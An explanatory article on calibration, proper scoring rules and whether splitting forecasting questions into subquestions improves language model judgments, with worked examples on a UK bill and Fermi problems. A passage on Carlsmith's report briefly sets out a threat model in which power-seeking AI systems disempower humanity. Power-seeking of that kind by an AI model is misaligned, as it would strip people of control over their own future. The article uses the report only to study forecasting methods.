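# Self-generated subquestions and the calibration of language model judgments

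## What calibration is and how a question can be split

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question directly, or it can first write and answer some smaller questions. The smaller questions are called subquestions, splitting the original question is called decomposition, and turning the subanswers into a final answer is called recomposition. Human forecasters have long used this method too, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock calls Fermi-ization. Whether it helps depends partly on whether one wants accurate answers or confidence levels that reflect how likely the answers are to be right. A method can improve accuracy while leaving the confidence levels no more reliable, or even making them less so.

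### One bill, forecast twice

Will the United Kingdom's Sentencing Bill, which the government introduced on 2 September 2025, receive Royal Assent (the monarch's formal approval, which makes a bill law) by 31 December 2025? This is one of 1,499 yes-or-no questions about the future that AI agents wrote for *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). Several language models then forecast the answers, using research that agents gathered in late October 2025. By then the bill had just completed its committee stage in the House of Commons, and the House of Commons Library listed the next stage for 29 October. The bill still had to go through all its stages in the House of Lords.

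Suppose a model answers directly and says 35%. (This and all other probabilities for this bill are invented.) It then tries again by first answering subquestions: how long the Lords usually take, whether they are likely to change the text, and whether the two Houses would settle a disagreement before Christmas. This time it says 20%. According to UK Parliament's *Sentencing Act 2026* (2026), Royal Assent came on 22 January 2026, three weeks late, so the answer was No and the second forecast was closer.

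That is very weak evidence for subquestions. An event with a 35% chance fails to happen about two times in three, so a forecaster who said 35% may have been exactly right. Bosse and colleagues similarly note about their own data that it takes outcomes on many questions to tell a well-calibrated 70% from a badly calibrated 60%. Judging a method therefore requires scoring it over a whole set of questions.

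### Scoring a set of probabilities

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so 20% of the events it calls 20% likely happen. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines a model as calibrated if a fraction p of the answers it holds with confidence p are correct. The two definitions are consistent because a 20% chance of Yes is 80% confidence in No. A forecaster is overconfident if its probabilities are more extreme than the observed frequencies, for instance if only 60% of the events it calls 90% likely happen.

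Refinement, which meteorologists call resolution, is distinct from calibration. It measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not, regardless of the exact probabilities the forecaster assigns.

The Brier score takes in both. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, so lower is better. On the bill, 35% costs 0.1225 and 20% costs 0.04. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that weather forecasters could not improve by writing down something other than what they believed. The squared error has this property, and statisticians call any score that has it proper. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so the original figures are double today's.)

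The log score is also proper. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. For the bill, a forecast of 20% scores ln 0.8, or −0.22. The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and a log score of −4.6, where there is no lower limit.

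The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − refinement + outcome uncertainty

Calibration error and refinement are computed from forecasts grouped by stated probability. Calibration error is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared gap between the group's stated probability and the frequency with which its events happened. Refinement is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared gap between the group's frequency and the base rate, which is the frequency across the whole set. Outcome uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate. It depends only on the questions, so a forecaster cannot change it.

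Here are ten forecasts on ten bills, four of which passed:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Passed | Observed frequency | Squared gap to stated probability | Squared gap to base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| All ten | 10 | 4 | 40% | 0.05 (average) | 0.04 (average) |

Outcome uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the Brier score is 0.05 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.25. Computing the score directly from the forecasts gives the same result. Seven forecasts were off by 0.1 and three were off by 0.9, so the mean squared error is 0.25.

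A second forecaster knows nothing about any particular bill and says 40% every time. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because 40% of the bills passed, but has zero refinement, because the forecasts don't distinguish one bill from another. The Brier score is 0.24, slightly better than that of the first forecaster, who knew something about the bills but was overconfident. If the first forecaster had said 20% and 60% instead of 10% and 90%, the score would have been 0.20.

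| Forecaster | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score | Log score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 10% or 90% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.20 |
| Always says 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.67 | 0 |
| Says 20% or 60% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.59 | 0 |

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the identity from this comparison. Calibration error is how much the forecaster's score would fall if each stated number were replaced with the observed frequency (0.25 − 0.20). Refinement is how much lower the corrected forecasts score than the base rate (0.24 − 0.20). Other proper scores, including the log score, split the same way. Real forecasts take many different values, so analysts group them into bins, and the three parts then no longer add up exactly.

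The last column shows expected calibration error, the measure that papers on language models report most often. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a model can push it towards zero by always stating its overall accuracy, and that the value also depends on the choice of bins. In the table, it does not distinguish the forecaster who knows nothing from the one who knows something and reports it properly. A low value alone is therefore weak evidence of a good forecaster, and an experiment on subquestions that reports only this measure does not show whether the method made the model better informed or merely more cautious.

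A model can be better calibrated than another and still have worse refinement. On the full question set of Bosse and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini had a slightly lower calibration error than the larger GPT-5 (0.015 against 0.018) but clearly worse refinement (0.067 against 0.076). About 29% of the events happened, which puts outcome uncertainty at 0.207, and GPT-5 had the better Brier score (0.149 against 0.155). *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) points out that the identity has a further consequence, which is that if the two Brier scores had been equal, neither model could have been better on both calibration and refinement.

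### Where a model's confidence comes from

A weather forecaster writes a number down. With a language model there are several places to look, and they need not agree.

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for a number. Models tend to give high ones. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a paper on how models revise probabilities, cites a 2024 finding by Xiong and colleagues that stated confidence falls mostly between 80 and 100% and mostly on multiples of five. Small models can be worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence whether or not they are correct.

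A probability can also be read from inside the model. The model produces text in small pieces, called tokens, and computes a probability for every candidate next token, so one can look up how much probability "Yes" gets as the first word of its reply. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) argue that this is the wrong quantity for events in the world. If a biased coin favors heads, a model trained to give correct answers does best by putting all its probability on the word "heads", even if the coin comes up tails fairly often. Similarly, a model could put 99% on the word "No" for the Sentencing Bill when 80% was the better estimate of the bill's failure. Wagner and Abend conclude that the model should report the probability as part of its answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a hybrid method that stops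 the model just before it writes its confidence, reads off the probability of each digit from 0 to 9, and averages the digits, weighted by those probabilities.

The third way is to ask the model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in its replies, and count the answers. If 16 of 20 replies are No, confidence in No is 80%. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that consistent answers may still be wrong. Wagner and Abend treat repeated sampling as a stand-in for token probabilities when a company hides them, so for forecasts the coin objection applies here too. A model that gives the bill a 20% chance and names the likelier outcome each time would reply No 20 times out of 20.

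In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) compared two measures of a model's confidence, its stated confidence and the token probability of its answer, across 20 combinations of five open models and four sets of factual questions. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text that came before the answer when they read its token probability. That change alone reversed which measure had the lower expected calibration error in 8 of the 20 combinations. A claim that a technique "improves calibration" therefore means little unless one knows how confidence was measured. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in developers' technical reports and model cards for nine recent model families.

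### Four ways to split the question

Decomposition covers several quite different procedures. The first three below end in a formula and the last does not.

**A chain of conditions.** Here one finds conditions that must all hold for the event to happen, and that together are enough for it. niplav (2024), a pseudonymous writer on forecasting, calls this multiplicative decomposition and writes it as

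P(X) = P(Y₁) × P(Y₂ given Y₁) × P(Y₃ given Y₁ and Y₂) × …

For the Sentencing Bill to receive Royal Assent before the end of the year, the Commons must first pass it by then (98%). Given that, the Lords must also pass it by then (34%). Given both, the two Houses must agree on one text and Royal Assent must follow in time (60%). The product is 20%. Each number after the first assumes that the earlier conditions have been met, and an error in any of the numbers carries over into the product. The Commons finished on 29 October, but the second condition failed because the Lords did not hold their final vote, the third reading, until 12 January.

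To split a question into **conditional cases**, a forecaster picks another event that would change the forecast, estimates the probability with and without it, and averages the two estimates, weighted by how likely each case is. For example, the Lords might have a 30% chance of finishing their committee stage by the end of November. If they do, the bill has a 50% chance of making the deadline, and if they do not, 7%. The answer is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.07, again about 20%. The bill can still become law in either case, whereas in a chain it cannot once one condition fails.

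A question can be split into a **list of exclusive routes**, which covers every way the event could happen, with no two able to occur together. The probabilities of the routes are then added up. A bill in the Lords has three routes to Royal Assent. First, the Lords can pass it unchanged, as happened to one bill of the same session after its Lords third reading on 22 July 2025, judging by UK Parliament's dates. Second, the Lords can make changes that the Commons accepts in full. Third, the Commons can refuse some of the changes, in which case the bill goes back and forth between the Houses. UK Parliament records that the Planning and Infrastructure Bill did this from 13 November into December 2025 and received Royal Assent on 18 December. If the probabilities of finishing by each route before the new year are 4%, 10% and 6%, the total is 20%. The Sentencing Bill itself ended up on the third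 route, where the exchange took two days.

**Evidence questions** have answers that bear on the forecast but don't combine by a fixed rule to produce it. One such question is how long bills like this one take. A bill that UK Parliament lists as introduced on 22 January 2025 became law on 2 December, more than ten months later, and the Sentencing Bill had four months. Another is what gaps the Lords normally leave between stages. The Institute for Government's *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation* gives two clear weekends before second reading, then 14 days before committee, another 14 before report stage and three sitting days before third reading. A bill that reaches the Lords on 30 October and spends one day in committee would therefore have its third reading on about 11 December, so the deadline was feasible, with little slack. The committee actually sat on three days, the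 last of them 3 December. A third question is whether the government has asked to fast-track the bill. The forecaster weighs all the answers and chooses a probability by judgment.

Bosse and colleagues used this last form when they tested decomposition. An agent wrote a few subquestions for each main question, GPT-5 researched and forecast them, and Gemini 3 Pro received the results along with the original research. The researchers prompted Gemini to use the subforecasts if they helped and to be careful not to anchor on them too much.

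The first three forms all gave 20% because the invented numbers are consistent. If a forecaster's beliefs obey the laws of probability, every valid split must return the direct estimate. Splitting can change the estimate only for forecasters, such as people and language models, whose beliefs are slightly inconsistent or who learn something while working on the parts.

### Who asks the subquestions

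Subquestions are self-generated when the model that gives the final judgment also writes them. niplav's prompt for GPT-4, for example, told the model to list as many factors as it liked that were "necessary and sufficient" for a Yes, estimate the probability of each given the ones before it, and multiply the estimates. The prompt's worked example multiplied the chances that a wife remembers to buy bread (0.75), that the car works (0.99), that the bakery is open (0.7) and that bread is left (0.9) to get 0.47. If niplav had written the factors for each question and asked only for the estimates, the subquestions would have been supplied. The difference matters because a model can choose bad subquestions, and supplying them hides that weakness. The experiment by Bosse and colleagues falls between the two, since an AI agent wrote the subquestions and a separate model call made the final judgment.

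Free step-by-step reasoning is a separate method, in which the prompt tells the model to think before it answers but leaves the form of the thinking open. The model may weigh considerations, recall a precedent or change its mind without setting out a separate question and answering it. niplav treats this method as a rival to the multiplication and guessed, at 55%, that a plain instruction to think step by step would do better. The distinction is blurry because a model reasoning freely may well pose itself questions. A fair test of subquestions still has to compare them with free reasoning of similar length, or it may attribute the effect of extra thinking to the subquestions.

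### The argument for splitting

People who recommend decomposition seldom spell out why it should work. niplav quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who describe the aim as "smaller and cognitively less demanding tasks", and that is only the first step. The full argument needs four premises:

- **P1:** The parts are easier than the whole. A model can estimate how long the Lords will take more accurately than it can estimate the fate of the bill.
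- **P2:** The errors in the parts do not line up. If the model is too hopeful about the Lords, it is not for that reason too hopeful about the Commons as well.
- **P3:** Together the parts cover the question. No route to Royal Assent, and no obstacle on the way, is missing from the list.
- **P4:** The recomposition is correct. The model multiplies where it should multiply, uses conditional probabilities where the formula needs them, and gives each piece of evidence its proper weight.
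- **Conclusion:** The recomposed answer is closer to the truth than the direct estimate.

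## How errors in the parts become errors in the whole

The argument for splitting a question depends heavily on P2, the premise that errors in the parts do not tend to go in the same direction. Multiplying three fairly good guesses can give a bad answer if all three are too high. For quantities, one can calculate how much error in the same direction is acceptable before a direct estimate would have been better.

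### When a product beats a direct estimate

In *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021) test AI systems on Fermi problems, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. Nobody can look up the answers to these questions, but people can estimate them from quantities that are easier to guess. For example, one can estimate how much coffee people drank at EMNLP 2019, a conference on language technology, from the number of attendees, the cups each of them drank and the litres in a cup.

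Orders of magnitude, or powers of ten, are a convenient unit for errors on Fermi problems. The error is the base-10 logarithm of the estimate minus that of the true value. An estimate ten times too high has an error of 1, one ten times too low has an error of −1, and one 2.5 times too high has an error of about 0.4. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so the error of the product is the sum of the factors' errors.

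The variance of a set of errors measures how widely they spread. For a sum of three errors it is

Var(e₁ + e₂ + e₃) = Var(e₁) + Var(e₂) + Var(e₃) + 2 Cov(e₁, e₂) + 2 Cov(e₁, e₃) + 2 Cov(e₂, e₃)

The covariance of two errors is positive if they tend to be too high together and too low together, and zero if they are unrelated. Suppose there are k parts, every part has a typical error (standard deviation) of s, and every pair of errors has correlation r. If the direct estimate has a typical error of d, splitting reduces the random error when

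k × s² × [1 + (k − 1) × r] < d²

Say a direct estimate of the coffee is typically off by 1.0 order of magnitude, a factor of ten, and each of the three parts by only 0.4. The result then depends on the correlation:

| Correlation between the parts' errors | Typical error of the product | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 7.5 |
| 0.54 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 1.12 | 13 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 16 |

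Splitting the question is more accurate than answering it directly up to an error correlation of 0.54 and less accurate beyond that, even though every part is much easier than the whole. Errors are correlated when they have a common source. Someone who imagines a bigger and livelier conference than the real one will guess too many attendees and too many cups. One misleading piece of evidence can have the same effect if several subanswers rely on it.

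So P1, the premise that the parts are easier, is too weak. With three parts, each part's error has to be below 58% of the direct error if the errors are unrelated, and below a third of it if they are perfectly correlated. Similarly, replacing a factor whose error is 0.4 with two new factors reduces the overall error only if each new factor has an error below 0.28, assuming unrelated errors.

The inequality covers only random error, whereas a constant bias adds up in full across the factors. If the estimator puts every factor 0.2 too high, the product is 0.6 too high on average. Even if the errors are otherwise unrelated, this bias raises the overall error from 0.69 to 0.92, which removes most of the advantage.

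When one guess is divided by another, positively correlated errors tend to cancel instead of compounding. In another of Kalyan and colleagues' examples, estimating how many pizza delivery trucks there are in Chicago, one might divide the number of deliveries per day by the number one truck can make. If both guesses are three times too high, the answer is exactly right. If each guess has an error of 0.4 and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the ratio has an error of 0.25, compared with 0.57 if the errors are unrelated.

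### Chains and conditional cases

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, treated a stated probability as a measurement with some random error. They derived the random error of the recomposed probability from the characteristics of its components and expressed the result as a percentage change from direct assessment. How much a component's error affects the recomposed probability depends on how the question is split, and a chain of conditions behaves quite differently from a pair of conditional cases.

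Suppose an event requires five steps, each with a true probability of 0.9 given the ones before. The event has a probability of 0.9⁵, or 0.59. A forecaster who judges one step at 0.8 and the others correctly gets 0.52, which is only slightly too low, but one who makes the same mistake on all five steps gets 0.33.

With conditional cases, the formula is

P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

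Let P(A given B) be 0.8 and P(A given not B) be 0.2. An error of 0.1 in P(B) then moves the answer by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 0.06. Errors in the two conditional estimates also shrink, because each estimate is multiplied by the probability of its case. If P(B) is 0.5, an error of 0.1 in either one moves the answer by 0.05. Putting all three numbers 0.1 too high gives 0.66 instead of 0.50. In a chain of three steps, putting each step 0.1 too low takes the answer from 0.73 to 0.51. With conditional cases, the answer must also lie between the two conditional estimates, whereas the answer from a chain can fall towards zero.

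The gain from conditional cases is correspondingly modest. If all three numbers have unrelated random errors of 0.1, the answer has an error of about 0.09, hardly better than a direct estimate with an error of 0.1. The error falls to 0.07 if the forecaster knows P(B) from good statistics. It rises to 0.12 instead if the errors in the two conditional estimates always coincide, for instance because the forecaster is too optimistic about A in both cases. The experiments on business students in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* are consistent with this. Conditional cases gave more accurate answers than direct assessment, partly because random errors averaged out.

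### Why long chains tend to come out low

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets were at 74%.

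Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks forecasts of this form are generally too low, for three reasons. Forecasters don't properly assume that the earlier stages went well when they judge a later one. They overlook ways to reach the outcome that skip a stage. And they prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list will make anything look unlikely. (A motivated sceptic, Yudkowsky adds, will be tempted to lengthen the list.)

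The first reason is the most important in Silver's case. NECSI's *a lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* likewise faults Silver for treating the stages as independent, like six coin tosses. Applying the method to every candidate shows the problem. If each of a dozen candidates had to win six coin tosses, their chances would add up to 19%, but they should add up to 100% because one candidate has to be nominated.

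A simple example shows how much dependence between stages can matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a candidate is a strong campaigner, who passes each stage with 95% probability, and an 80% chance that the candidate is a weak one, who passes each with 40%. The chance of passing the first stage is 51%, close to Silver's 50%. Raising 51% to the sixth power gives less than 2%, but the true chance of passing all six stages is 15%, nearly all of it from the strong campaigner. After four successes, the candidate is 89% likely to be strong, and the chance of passing the last two stages is 82%.

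A forecaster could get this right by raising the probability at each stage. Yudkowsky argues that people don't raise it enough, because imagining that Trump has won four stages changes their minds less than watching it happen. It is easier to split on the hidden cause first and then build a chain within each case, as the model does.

The preference for middling probabilities doesn't require a failure of logic. Suppose a judge estimates a probability by recalling similar cases and counting how many turned out well, but misremembers the outcome of one case in eight, whether it was good or bad. On average, a true 0.9 comes out as 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8, which is 0.8. This judge puts the five-step chain at 0.33 instead of 0.59. Asked directly about the whole event, the same judge would say 0.57 on average, because errors in the two directions nearly cancel when the true probability is close to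 one half.

Yudkowsky cited Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) as an egregious example, and Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Each probability in the estimate was conditional on the earlier steps going well, and Kaufman saw no other route to revival worth counting. Kaufman conceded that it is hard to condition on surprising events, and that an early version had so many "other" categories that together they came to a 75% chance of failure. But Kaufman considers the method sound if the estimator handles these problems deliberately. Businesses use it to predict what share of people will complete a series of steps, and according to Kaufman it works much better than guessing the overall rate. However, a business can often measure the rate at each step, which nobody can do for cryonics.

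The dispute over a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, shows how hard it is to settle such arguments. Carlsmith estimated the chance that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. In its shortest form, his argument has three steps: building sufficiently advanced systems becomes possible and affordable, making them safe turns out to be much harder than making unsafe ones that look attractive to use, and the unsafe ones disempower humanity. Multiplying his probabilities for the steps gave about 5%.

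Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, that anyone trying to look reasonably uncertain about n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ. This works out to 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for the six in the report's longer version, and 5% lies between them. Soares's own estimates came to 77% for the three steps and 69% for the six, so the longer list lowered the answer even for someone watching for the effect.

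Carlsmith replied that some events really do need many things to go a certain way. One example is being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. The skill is in finding how many steps an argument actually has, and a common cause that links several of them should become a premise of its own. Carlsmith thought three steps was close to the minimum here, and that other routes to catastrophe made up a fairly small part of the total probability.

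Soares also suggested building a chain for the opposite outcome. In his illustration, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers are competent about safety. Illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give survival a 22.5% chance, and hence catastrophe 77.5%. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without all three. That is a good objection, but Soares had made the same one to the original chain, arguing that its conditions were not all necessary. Two plausible-looking chains therefore put the probability of the same event at 5% and 77.5%. Building both is a useful check, because a forecaster who accepts both sets of numbers has contradicted themselves.

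A year later, according to *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. The revision doesn't show that the chain was at fault, and the outcome that could test it may be decades away. Silver's forecast has a known outcome, but it is one case, chosen because it went wrong. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* looked for systematic evidence on multiplied probabilities and found hardly any, for or against. Most of the studies it found concern other kinds of splitting, such as separating the trend in a series of figures from its seasonal swings.

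If chains do produce probabilities that are too low, the forecasts may still keep their refinement. A forecaster who splits every question into five steps and always judges the steps somewhat too low will be badly calibrated, but may still give likelier events higher probabilities. A correction learned from past results could then remove most of the error. If some questions are split into three steps and others into ten, the forecasts also lose refinement, since an event may get a low probability merely because it was described in more detail.

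### Why long lists of routes tend to come out high

The opposite bias appears when a forecaster lists routes to an event and adds up their probabilities. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered an explanation in 1994, called support theory. On this account people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some degree of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of one description against another is

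P(A rather than B) = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

A description that lists several possibilities gets at least as much support as a general description of the same possibilities, because it brings to mind some that people would otherwise overlook or underrate.

A forecaster's probability that the Sentencing Bill becomes law can rise even when the forecaster has learned nothing new about the bill. In an example with invented numbers, "it becomes law by the end of the year" has support 2 and "it does not" has support 3, so the judged probability is 2/5, or 40%. If the question instead names the bill's three routes to Royal Assent, and each has support 1, their total is 3 and the probability becomes 3/6, or 50%. Judging each route separately can inflate the total further. If "anything other than this route" has support 4, each route gets 1/5 and the sum is 60%.

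The forgetful judge from the previous example makes the same mistake for a different reason. Suppose an event can happen by five mutually exclusive routes, each with a true probability of 0.1, so the event's true probability is 0.5. The judge puts each route at 0.2 on average, so the total is 1.0 and the event looks certain. Drifting towards the middle therefore makes the judge's combined estimates too low for chains and too high for lists of routes.

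Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, describe a related problem, partition dependence. People who have to divide probability among several listed possibilities tend to start from equal shares and adjust too little, so the answer depends on how somebody drew up the list. Suppose the bill really has a 20% chance and the forecaster moves 30% of the way from the true probabilities towards equal shares. The effect depends on which side of the question has more entries:

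| Possibilities listed | Judged chance that the bill makes the deadline |
|---|---|
| Passes in time; does not | 29% |
| Three routes to passing; does not | 36.5% |
| Passes in time; three ways to fail | 21.5% |

Splitting the failures brings the forecast closest to the truth here only because success is unlikely. In general, the side with more entries gets more probability. This is a particular danger with self-generated subquestions, because a model that writes four questions about what could delay a bill and one about what could speed it up biases its forecast toward delay before estimating anything.

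Chains have a similar weakness, since one can usually choose the number of steps. Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher, gives the example of surviving superintelligent AI for a hundred years. Someone who splits this into single years, and thinks a 99% chance of surviving each one sounds reasonable, is committed to a 63% chance of dying within the century. Few people who accept the yearly figure would have given that answer if asked about the whole century directly. A forecaster can guard against this by splitting the same question in two ways and comparing the results.

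The evidence that language models share these human biases is indirect. As the previous section noted, models tend to state confidence between 80 and 100%, not near the middle of the scale. A model that judged each step at 0.9 when its true probability was 0.8 would overestimate a five-step chain, putting it at 0.59 instead of 0.33. An easy partial test for the bias is to ask a model for the whole and the parts in separate conversations, then compare the direct estimate with the product or sum of the parts. Even before the outcome is known, a gap shows that the model is inconsistent, though finding out which estimate was wrong requires outcomes.

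### Whether a model's errors cancel

Even an unbiased judge needs errors that are at least partly unrelated. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested how much it helps to ask models the same question many times. They gave 529 of Kalyan and colleagues' Fermi problems to 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and collected 2.51 million answers, typically about 350 from each model on each question.

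They divided the error of each answer, in orders of magnitude, into three parts:

error = the model's overall bias + its average deviation on this question + what varies from one answer to the next

Averaging many answers to the same question reduces only the variation between those answers. In the median model, the deviation shared by all answers to a question accounted for 0.906 of the variance, so a model whose answer was a hundred times too high tended to be about that far off every time it answered that question. If ρ is this share, N answers are equivalent to N / [1 + (N − 1) × ρ] independent ones, so thirty answers are equivalent to 1.10 independent ones.

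Averaging thirty answers reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single answer, and by 5.4% at best. The reduction would have been 74 to 79% if the answers had been right on average for each question. Combining different models helped somewhat more. A mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams that each used only one model, but it didn't clearly beat the best of the five. Different models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction.

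These errors are in whole answers, so they are only indirect evidence about errors in the parts. A model may overestimate the number of attendees every time and underestimate the number of cups every time, and the two errors could cancel in the product. The variance condition depends on the correlation between errors on different parts, which Fortuna and Bertalanič did not measure. Their result does make it doubtful that asking for a weak subanswer thirty times will fix it.

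Some of their findings suggest that errors in the parts could go in the same direction. Every model's estimates were too high on average, and such a bias compounds when factors are multiplied. All 15 models also overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated those above a billion. Many factors in a Fermi problem are below a million, so if the pattern holds for subquestions, the product will tend to be too high.

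Fortuna and Bertalanič also tried to make the errors differ by giving the members of a five-model team different strategies. In one version, they told one model to start from a large total and scale down, another to start from a single unit and scale up, another to multiply a rate by a time, and so on. Team error hardly changed (−0.013 orders of magnitude, 95% interval −0.091 to 0.067). Because each model always had the same strategy, the test could not separate the effect of the strategies from differences between the models.

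A second version rotated five complete prompt templates among the models. Each template prescribed a different method: building a chain of factors, comparing the quantity with a known one, setting upper and lower bounds, working backwards from the units, or labelling every number as known, bounded or to be dropped. Error fell by 0.104, or 4.6%, but the drop was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing six such changes. This is weak evidence that splitting a question in varied ways helps.

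The most relevant comparison for splitting is probably one in which the models listed factors and a calculator multiplied them, which the researchers designed to remove arithmetic mistakes. Error rose by 0.540 orders of magnitude, and the share of individual answers that were off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. The researchers attribute this to the choice of factors, and say that a product of several wrong factors can be further off than a single wrong guess. In terms of the variance condition, the errors in the parts were too large for cancellation to offset.

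The ordinary prompt also told models to break the quantity into factors, but it required the final number before the reasoning. The researchers had switched off the models' separate thinking modes, so no written subanswer could have influenced that number. The calculator prompt put the factors first. The test therefore comes fairly close to comparing a direct estimate with a multiplied one, and the direct estimate was more accurate. But the ordinary prompt had itself done better than an earlier version that didn't mention factors, by 0.20 orders of magnitude in the six models that ran both. An instruction to decompose can evidently help even when the model gives its answer before writing down any parts, perhaps because the prompt also warned about dropped powers of ten.

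None of the 15 models had more than 73 billion parameters, and the study included no frontier or reasoning models, which may well choose better factors. The missing correlation would not be difficult to measure. Kalyan and colleagues gave each of their questions a worked solution, usually with two subquestions and sometimes as many as ten, and included a value for every part. The values are not always accurate, but one could compare a model's subanswers with them to see directly whether its errors are correlated.

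## Fermi-ization: evidence from human estimators and forecasters

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people estimate better when they split a question into parts. Typically one group answers the whole question and another answers the parts, so the results show whether people's errors are small and varied enough for splitting to help. Splitting has greatly improved estimates of some large quantities, such as the world's wheat harvest, but the results for probabilities are mixed.

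### Piano tuners and polonium

Tetlock and Gardner, in *Upgrading Your Vision*, explain Fermi-ization with a puzzle that Fermi set for students: how many piano tuners are there in Chicago? Most people would name a number without knowing where it came from. Tetlock and Gardner ask what information would answer the question, and decide that four facts would be enough. These are the number of pianos, how often people have them tuned, how long a tuning takes, and how many hours a year a tuner works. They don't know any of the four, so they guess, and split further where they can:

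| Part | Reasoning | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| People in Chicago | Midpoint of a range from 1.5 to 3.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Pianos | One person in 100 owns one, and schools, concert halls and bars double the number | 50,000 |
| Hours of tuning needed per year | One tuning a year, two hours each | 100,000 |
| Hours one tuner works per year | 40 hours × 50 weeks, less 20% for travel | 1,600 |
| Piano tuners | 100,000 ÷ 1,600 | 62.5 |

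The psychologist Daniel Levitin found 83 listings in the Chicago phone book, many of them duplicates, so the estimate is probably close. This is weak evidence for the method, since a book on forecasting is unlikely to illustrate the method with a failure. Some of the guesses had almost no evidence behind them, and the answer changes in proportion to each one. If one person in 50 owned a piano, and institutions again doubled the number, the answer would be 125. Tetlock and Gardner accept that the method still involves guessing, but they claim that splitting the question makes the guesses easier to inspect and tends to give a more accurate answer than the first number that comes to mind.

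Forecasters can also split questions about events. In *Superforecasting*, Gardner (2016) uses the question of whether French or Swiss investigators would find raised levels of polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader who died in 2004. Gardner asks how the answer could turn out to be yes. First, scientists must be able to detect polonium eight years after a death. Second, the polonium must have got into the remains, which could have happened in three ways: Israel poisoned Arafat, somebody else poisoned him, or somebody contaminated the remains later. Even without multiplying any probabilities, a forecaster who splits the question this way is reminded that it is about a laboratory test result, and may be less tempted to answer an easier question, such as whether Israel would have been willing to kill Arafat.

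### What the Good Judgment Project tested

Tetlock's advice is credible because of the Good Judgment Project, which he led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. The project won a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, held from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of geopolitical events, mostly less than a year ahead. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the project's randomized trial of a training module that took about an hour. Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 12% lower than those of untrained forecasters in each of the four years.

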